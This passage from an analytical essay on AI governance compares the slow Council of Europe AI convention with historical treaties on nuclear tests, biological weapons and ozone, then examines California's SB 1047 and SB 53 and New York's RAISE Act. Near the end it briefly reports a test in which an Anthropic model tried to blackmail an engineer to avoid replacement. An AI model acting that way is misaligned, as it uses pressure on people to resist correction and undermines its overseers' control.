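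The treaty's loose form also predates both the surge and the bargaining. CAHAI's 2020 study set out the option of a "framework" convention, which states broad principles and leaves countries much freedom in applying them. Stoyanova recounts CAHAI's reasons: detailed duties might be premature, more countries would agree to be bound by a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The Council of Europe's usual practice explains the secrecy better than it explains the loose duties. In 1965 its ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers for its treaties, and when Stoyanova asked for those of the AI convention in 2025, the secretariat said they were not public. But most of its treaties are not framework conventions. CAHAI proposed an unusually flexible form because of its views on AI and on how to get countries to join.

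Several EU governments, including those of France and Germany, also preferred a modest treaty with many members to a strict one with few. They gave up little by doing so, since the AI Act would protect their citizens either way.

More publicity might still have changed some details. If American officials wanted to avoid the embarrassment of openly exempting companies, as Euractiv's account implies, wider coverage would have made the compromise harder to defend. But it might also have led the United States to walk away, leaving a stricter treaty without the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. The Bletchley summit received far more attention, and it produced a text with no legal duties. Low attention probably helped governments keep their exemptions, but the form chosen in 2020 and the limits of American law seem to have mattered more.

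### One ratification in two years

The convention will enter into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but counts only towards the five because it is not a member of the Council. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatories and no ratification except the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

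The convention is not yet in force, so it doesn't yet meet the definition of a binding rule and is a weaker counterexample to the awareness claim than its reputation suggests. Governments negotiated it, and 20 countries and the EU signed it, without widespread public interest or concern about AGI. If it enters into force, it will also show that a binding AI treaty doesn't need either. Even then, people who think that only rules on catastrophic risk need awareness of the stakes could fairly reply that this is a human rights treaty.

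The delay is not unusual so far. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime also needed five ratifications, three of them from member states, and entered into force in July 2004, about 31 months after it opened for signature in November 2001. The Council's first data protection convention, which needed five ratifications too, took from January 1981 to October 1985. The AI convention had been open for 27 months in early December 2026. To match the cybercrime treaty, it would need four more ratifications by the end of that month, which looks unlikely. It could take two more years and still be as quick as the data protection convention.

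The AI convention's initial support was not unusually low. Nine countries and the EU signed it on the first day. By comparison, the Council of Europe (2026) reports that eight countries and the EU have signed its new treaty on recovering criminals' assets.

The EU's role makes the required number of ratifications harder to reach. The EU signed and ratified for its 27 members, so they don't need to do so separately, and none of them appears on the list of signatories. That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU to supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but several of the other signatories are very small countries with few officials. They would need to provide independent oversight and a way for people to complain, and Hoxtell warns that smaller states may lack the resources for this.

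Since the negotiations began, governments have also come to talk more about economic competition and national security than about shared rules. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under Trump. The treaty can enter into force without the United States, but other governments may see less point in joining.

Low attention explains the slow ratification better than it explains the loose duties. The convention requires fairly little of most governments and lets them decide how to deal with companies, so business has little reason to oppose it. A government that has signed such a treaty but not ratified it for two years probably just has more urgent things to do, and few voters are likely to complain about the delay.

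## Earlier treaties on dangerous technologies

One AI treaty, ratified only by the EU, is too little evidence to judge whether public attention produces treaties. Governments have also made binding agreements on other dangerous technologies, and scholars have debated why for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites several of these agreements, including a 1922 naval treaty, nuclear arms agreements, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

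Public attention varied widely among three of these older treaties. Public fear of radioactive fallout preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Officials and scientists did more than voters to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. American consumers turned against aerosol sprays more than a decade before the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of a crewman. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes the fear that followed. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90 was showing up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, ran newspaper advertisements against testing and drew thousands to a rally in New York.

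The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. On 5 August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it came into force that October.

In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (Foreign Policy In Focus), the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the disarmament campaign with producing the treaty. Graham (1989), who analysed 42 national and 18 state polls, agrees in *The Politics of Failure* that public opinion mattered but disputes the usual story about fallout. The table shows some of Graham's results and Boyer's figure for late 1959.

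| What Americans told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|
| Nuclear testing was a top issue (unprompted), 1956–61 | 1–5% |
| Nuclear testing interested them or was important (prompted), 1946–63 | 34% on average |
| Fallout was their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban, 1958–63 | About 10–20% |
| American testing should continue, 1946–63 | 60% on average |
| The pause in testing should continue, late 1959 | 77% |

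The last two results conflict less than they seem to. The pause applied to the Soviet Union too, and Graham found that Americans mostly opposed stopping alone but supported stopping together. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily. Graham thinks voters took his call as a proposal to stop alone. Eisenhower's administration did not read the result as a vote against a joint ban, and began to move towards one.

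In Graham's account, public support helped start the talks and later helped get the treaty through the Senate, but it had less influence on the bargaining in between. Graham holds campaigners partly responsible for the treaty's limits. By pressing for a halt that had little public support, they obscured the strong support for a joint ban, and Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to seek a partial treaty. This judgment may be too hard on the campaigners, since better polling would not have settled the dispute over inspections.

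A ban on all tests needed some way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year. They later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept two or three at most, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. American opinion made compromise harder. In a July 1957 poll that Graham cites, 80 per cent thought they couldn't count on the Soviet Union to keep a test ban agreement. Voters supported a treaty, but their distrust gave politicians a reason to demand inspections that the Soviet Union would refuse. The partial ban avoided the problem because countries could detect tests above ground from outside.

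### What moved Kennedy and Khrushchev

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that the share of answers naming foreign affairs as America's most important problem rose from 35 per cent in August to 72 per cent in November. But by April 1963 only 5 per cent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. Public fear of war was therefore unusually low when negotiators met in Moscow that July.

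The crisis probably had a stronger effect on the leaders. In December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections. The crisis gave both men a reason to try again, but they still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until late spring.

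Kennedy and Khrushchev also had strategic reasons for a test ban. Kennedy had supported one since 1956, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says he believed it would keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. He worried most about China. Khrushchev feared a West German bomb, and the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China. Khrushchev did not have to win a free election, so voters could directly pressure only the American side.

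Norman Cousins, a co-chairman of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy called for a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Cousins came from the public campaign, but in 1963 he was useful because he could talk to both leaders.

Once the treaty had dealt with most of the fallout, the public became less concerned about nuclear war. According to Boyer, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did by 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in 1964 and disbanded. The treaty stayed in force despite this, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. France and China had not signed,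 and Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes that China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

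The evidence that the public was paying attention to biological weapons is indirect. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and by 1969 people at home and abroad were criticizing the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. Both cases involved chemicals, so they are poor evidence that many voters were thinking about biological weapons.

Scientists were more directly involved. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, happened to meet Meselson at an airport while looking into the subject. Kissinger then took his findings to the National Security Council, which overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. Statecraft's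 *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the later decision on toxins to Meselson alone. Meselson told Rezek, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that Nixon hesitated little once officials put the matter before him.

These accounts come from a foundation that promotes Nixon's legacy and from interviews with a scientist about his own work, so they may overstate what each man did. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* emphasises military calculation instead. American planners feared that poorer countries would use germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but if Nixon renounced them, other governments might conclude that they weren't worth having. Criticism over Vietnam was probably another factor, according to the review.

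Scholars still disagree about how much each reason mattered, but every reason except the one about Vietnam concerns a small number of well-informed people. If the military explanation is right, American officials understood the stakes and hoped that other governments would underestimate the weapons. Teaching every government how powerful germ warfare could be might have made the treaty harder to reach.

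The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. The later START I treaty on nuclear weapons had much stricter verification. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), it allowed short-notice inspections and let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock.

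More public attention might not have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections, and a biological weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. Attentive American voters might have demanded the checks they wanted for a nuclear test ban, and the negotiations might have failed. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it had less to lose from an unverified treaty on them than from an unverified nuclear agreement.

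### The ozone layer and DuPont

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosols, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the response of DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

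Consumers acted faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A dozen states considered bills, and Oregon passed a ban. The national ban on non-essential CFC aerosols came in 1978, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme.

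Then attention faded. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs, but new reports soon lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes, since customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a rapid loss, and researchers still disagreed about whether industrial chemicals had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because it frightened people in a way that a gradual decline would not have. EPA officials soon called for an 85 per cent cut in CFC production.

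DuPont reviewed the science in June 1986 and publicly supported international limits on CFCs that September. It expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred a treaty that would also bind its European rivals. It also stood to profit from substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs and which only a few large companies could make. The substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs, and CFCs earned little profit by then.

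According to Macmillan, only two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to cut CFC production by about half by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont's managers decided to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that world production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by 99 per cent.

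Scholars disagree about who deserves credit for the Montreal Protocol. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) notes that people often cite it as one of the clearest examples of business influence over an environmental treaty. Others credit a network of scientists and officials who persuaded governments and companies, including DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe think that political pressure, science and profit were all necessary. One case can't prove that, but the dates suggest that business and public attention both contributed. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s, but they became attractive only when the ozone hole made regulation likely.

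### Attention and strictness

In the test ban and ozone cases, public attention made an agreement more likely, but how strict it was depended largely on other things. Disagreement over inspections limited the test ban, and the prospect of substitutes made deep cuts in CFCs affordable. The aerosol ban of the 1970s fits this pattern, since manufacturers could easily switch to another propellant, while a proposal to restrict other uses of CFCs stalled. Even under the Montreal Protocol, governments were slower to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, because replacing it was less profitable. The Biological Weapons Convention had the broadest ban of the three treaties and probably the least public attention, but also the weakest enforcement.

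Governments reached agreement in all three cases, which makes attention look more effective than it is. Graham's study also covers a failure. After the bombing of Hiroshima, public opinion was the main reason the American government proposed international control of atomic energy. But public opinion also helped turn the first American plan into the much tougher Baruch plan of 1946, which was almost impossible to negotiate, and no treaty followed.

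Graham concludes that public support above 70 per cent tends to make governments act and deters opponents from challenging a decision. The AI Policy Institute's poll put support for mandatory AI safety standards above that level, so by Graham's standard Congress should already have acted. The public gives AI low priority, but that was also true of nuclear testing. The difference may be that Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a test ban agreement. Broad but shallow support can help a president who is already trying to pass a measure, but it may do much less to persuade a president to try.

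### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Scientists could measure strontium-90 in milk and ozone over Antarctica, but nobody can measure a future loss of control over AI. The contrast is only partial, because in a 1961 poll 61 per cent of Americans did not think there was enough radiation in the air to be a danger at the time. People can support action against a later harm, but being able to detect something already probably helps. Tests of what AI models can do are perhaps the closest equivalent, though most people need an expert to explain the results.

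The ozone treaty affected fewer than half a dozen major producers, and the test ban depended on three governments. Frontier AI models also come from only a few companies, but other developers can catch up, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Critics point to the large role of private companies, the speed of AI development and the agency's own trouble enforcing its rules.

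DuPont could stop selling one chemical and charge more for another, but an AI company that agreed not to train more capable models would give up the product it was competing to build. Rules on testing and security are closer to the ozone case, because a developer that already meets them might gain if its rivals had to do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe thought climate change lacked the favourable economics of ozone, because the costs of acting would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely. The same would be true of strict limits on frontier AI.

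Verification may be the biggest difference. Countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, but satellite pictures of a data centre can't show which model its chips are training. Biological weapons are a closer parallel, since the same equipment can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. Where formal verification isn't possible, some researchers reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggest relying on norms, openness and contacts between experts. Those measures might help, but the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty for years despite the strong norm behind it.

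## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

A state can regulate AI developers on its own territory without persuading any foreign government. California was the obvious place to try because most of the leading American developers are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on catastrophic risk, after a loud public fight, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York soon rewrote its own RAISE Act to match much of it. The two Californian bills had the same author and subject and went to the same governor, so they make a good test of how much attention matters compared with how strict a bill is.

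### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that went to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Biden's executive order had used the same computation threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model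 doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity.

If there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not have released the model, or even used it internally for much beyond training and testing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify their customers.

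The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that would be up to $100 million and then $300 million, plus any damages. The main duty was to take reasonable care, so a developer wasn't automatically liable when its model did harm. A court would have considered how good the safety plan was, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers.

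### Support and opposition

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk also backed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Their opposition probably mattered more to Newsom, a Democrat, than Republican opposition would have.

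Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, claimed "overwhelming public support" for the bill in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), but polls gave conflicting results. In a late August poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent of Californians supported the bill and 13 per cent opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, whose question mentioned fines on start-ups and companies leaving the state, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Both organisations had a stake in the result, and few respondents are likely to have had a settled view on a bill about training computation. Whether SB 1047 had the 70 per cent support at which Graham expects governments to act therefore depends on which poll was more accurate.

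### The objections and what the sponsors changed

Opponents said the bill would crush start-ups. The sponsors replied that hardly any start-up would train a model large enough to be covered, and they amended the bill to make this clearer. An early version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee set its threshold by computation, so it would have covered smaller companies over time as computing prices fell. Adding the $100 million minimum prevented this. The sponsors also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury over false safety statements, which had alarmed founders.

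The complaint about open models was harder to answer. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies or stop them from removing safeguards. The final bill applied its shutdown requirement only to models the developer still controlled, and it treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training as a separate developer. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications wouldn't make the model dangerous. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its best models, which would have hurt start-ups that built on those models, even though the bill didn't cover the start-ups themselves.

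Critics also warned that the bill would help China by driving developers out of California. Wiener answered that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever the company was based. The sponsors made no amendment specifically to address this criticism. They could also have pointed to the bill's security duties, which required protection against hackers with the skills and resources of a foreign state and might have made it harder for China to steal American models.

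Many opponents thought the risks were speculative. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener told TechCrunch, as Engadget reports, and this time he wanted to act before they did. The sponsors still made substantial concessions. Developers would have to take reasonable care rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the attorney general could seek the large penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat.

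The members of Congress argued that a single state shouldn't regulate a matter of national security. The sponsors replied that Congress had passed no law on it. Their bill did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. They also replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency.

These concessions more or less won over Anthropic, but few others. Leicht notes that companies outside the leading group and academics who favoured open models mostly remained opposed despite substantial changes.

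### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

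But he rejected the two objections that would have ruled out any such law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress didn't act. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. Nobody had to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe for those bills to pass, which fits the narrower version of the awareness claim.

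The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Gavin Newsom and said SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)). SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) noted that he had sided with most, but not all, of Silicon Valley.

Newsom's main reason for the veto is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out even more of the small but dangerous models he said he was worried about. Business groups made this point in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Either Newsom decided after the year's work that size was an acceptable test, or he had cared more about the burden on companies than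 his veto message suggested.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also compared secrecy about AI risks with the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer.

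Wiener already had a modest bill in progress, which the state Senate had passed by 37 votes to 0 in May. In July he added a transparency regime based on the report, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Then the bill began to shrink. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed what its supporters had given up to meet objections. The main changes:

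- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors, such as outside testers;
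- made companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally confidential.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The last major amendments are dated 5 September, the committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the legislature had finished with it by 13 September. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. This is close to what Culpepper means by quiet politics, because most of the public argument had happened the year before and companies did well in the final detailed drafting.

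The provisions that remained still require more than paperwork. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. Companies had made a similar promise at the Seoul summit, with no penalty for breaking it. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

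The California Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had kept several ideas that Newsom had rejected, including yearly audits and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

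Governor Kathy Hochul did not respond until December. Her draft replaced the bill's text with near-verbatim language from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). The sponsors gave up the audits, the release ban and a coverage test based on spending on computation. That test would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue and some Chinese developers.

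In return, lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and got a new oversight office, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill that month on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The amended law is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that it has no whistleblower section of its own, unlike SB 53 and the original bill.

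| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer sets its own and must follow it | Similar, with more detail required |
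| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious risks | No specific protection |
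| Largest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | New board, with power over regulations | Office of Emergency Services, with very limited power to make rules | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with broad power to make rules |

A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose 0.2 per cent of it to a $1 million penalty. The leading developers earn far more, so the fine alone will hardly change their behaviour, but bad publicity or a lawsuit after a false statement might.

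Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws therefore count as binding rules aimed at catastrophe, including loss of control.

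### When state legislators agree

Legislators of both parties can support AI bills, but their agreement depends a lot on what a bill does. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, supports this with a survey and four case studies. The survey went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded.

About two thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Republicans and Democrats were also about equally worried about social and ethical risks. But they disagreed about how to regulate. Formal government regulation was favoured by 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation. Party differences also depended on how AI was used. For police use, 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed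 the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

The four cases follow the same pattern. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill began as a measure against racial bias, and some legislators objected. Its Republican sponsor then focused on opening the software to public inspection, dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias, and won unanimous support. The same year, Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews, with votes from both parties. In 2021 Illinois added a requirement to report applicants' race, and some Republicans voted against it.

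Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines, with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other. A year later, a stricter law on facial recognition in schools and policing got Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses from industry opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues think it also helped that the bill combined policing with education, where party positions were less fixed.

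Business influence can also push Republicans towards regulation. Idaho's bill had help from the bail industry, which would lose customers if software led judges to release more defendants without bail.

SB 53 looks designed from this advice, since it relies on disclosure rather than prohibition and draws on a report by academics. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", because one party sees a first step and the other sees a way to avoid anything stronger. No California senator voted against SB 53 at first, but eight did once the bill contained real duties for developers.

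The study is less useful for explaining the veto of SB 1047. Its response rate was about 2 per cent, nobody from California took part, and the survey came before ChatGPT. All its cases are laws that passed, so they can't show why a bill fails. The study also measures a different division from the one over SB 1047, which was largely among Democrats and about the technology industry.

### Did the fight over SB 1047 help or hurt?

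Two months after the veto, Leicht drew on SB 1047 and other cases to warn that early bills create an organised opposition. The bill's critics now knew each other and had their arguments ready. Leicht also feared that vivid warnings about dangers that hadn't yet appeared might make officials doubt later, better-founded warnings. Support from groups such as the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, made it easier for critics to say that the bill's backers simply wanted to slow AI down.

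He was right that the opposition would come back, but it didn't stop Wiener from passing another law within a year, and the failure of SB 1047 shaped much of that law. Newsom commissioned the expert report because he had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on that report while keeping the old bill's threshold and its plan for a public computing centre. Newsom had also publicly committed himself in the veto message to the view that "safety protocols must be adopted", and it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

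There is strong evidence for the rival explanation, that SB 53 passed because it required less of developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, telling legislators that it would "formalize practices" that many developers, including Anthropic, already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Three business groups that opposed SB 53 unless amended praised its latest changes. New York provides the best test, because the RAISE Act still contained a release ban and audits when it reached Hochul. Attention to AI was by then, if anything, higher than in 2024, but she signed only after the legislature agreed to remove the ban and the audits. Both governors thus accepted disclosure requirements but rejected legal limits on whether a company could release a model.

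But the laws' light burden doesn't explain why anyone wanted a law on catastrophic risk in the first place. Several business groups opposed even the reduced SB 53, and doing nothing would have been easier for both governors. Some of the people involved were also plainly concerned about AGI. In its analysis, the Assembly committee told legislators that companies were racing to build AGI, cited the experts' statement on extinction, and described a test in which one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Committee staff write such analyses and members may only skim them, so they are better evidence of what legislators were given to read than of why they voted as they did. Still, nothing comparable appears in the official case for the American chip controls.

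Most likely, attention to catastrophic risk put a law on the agenda and kept it there after the veto, and the weaker duties got it signed. Attention probably also hurt SB 1047 by bringing in investors and members of Congress who might have ignored a quieter bill, although the release ban and penalties would have given large developers reason to fight it anyway. The case supports fairly well the claim that awareness helps produce some binding rule on catastrophic risk, but it is evidence against predicting that the rule will be strict.

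### The two laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. By 1 January 2027, the office must publish its first anonymised report on incidents, and the state's technology department must advise on whether the definitions need updating. Until the first report appears, outsiders can read the companies' own documents but have little official information about incidents.

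GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early might lock in bad rules and too late might leave people exposed. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, co-wrote the report, so its sympathetic view is unsurprising. The argument depends on companies reporting the incidents that matter, and the first big test of that reporting went badly.

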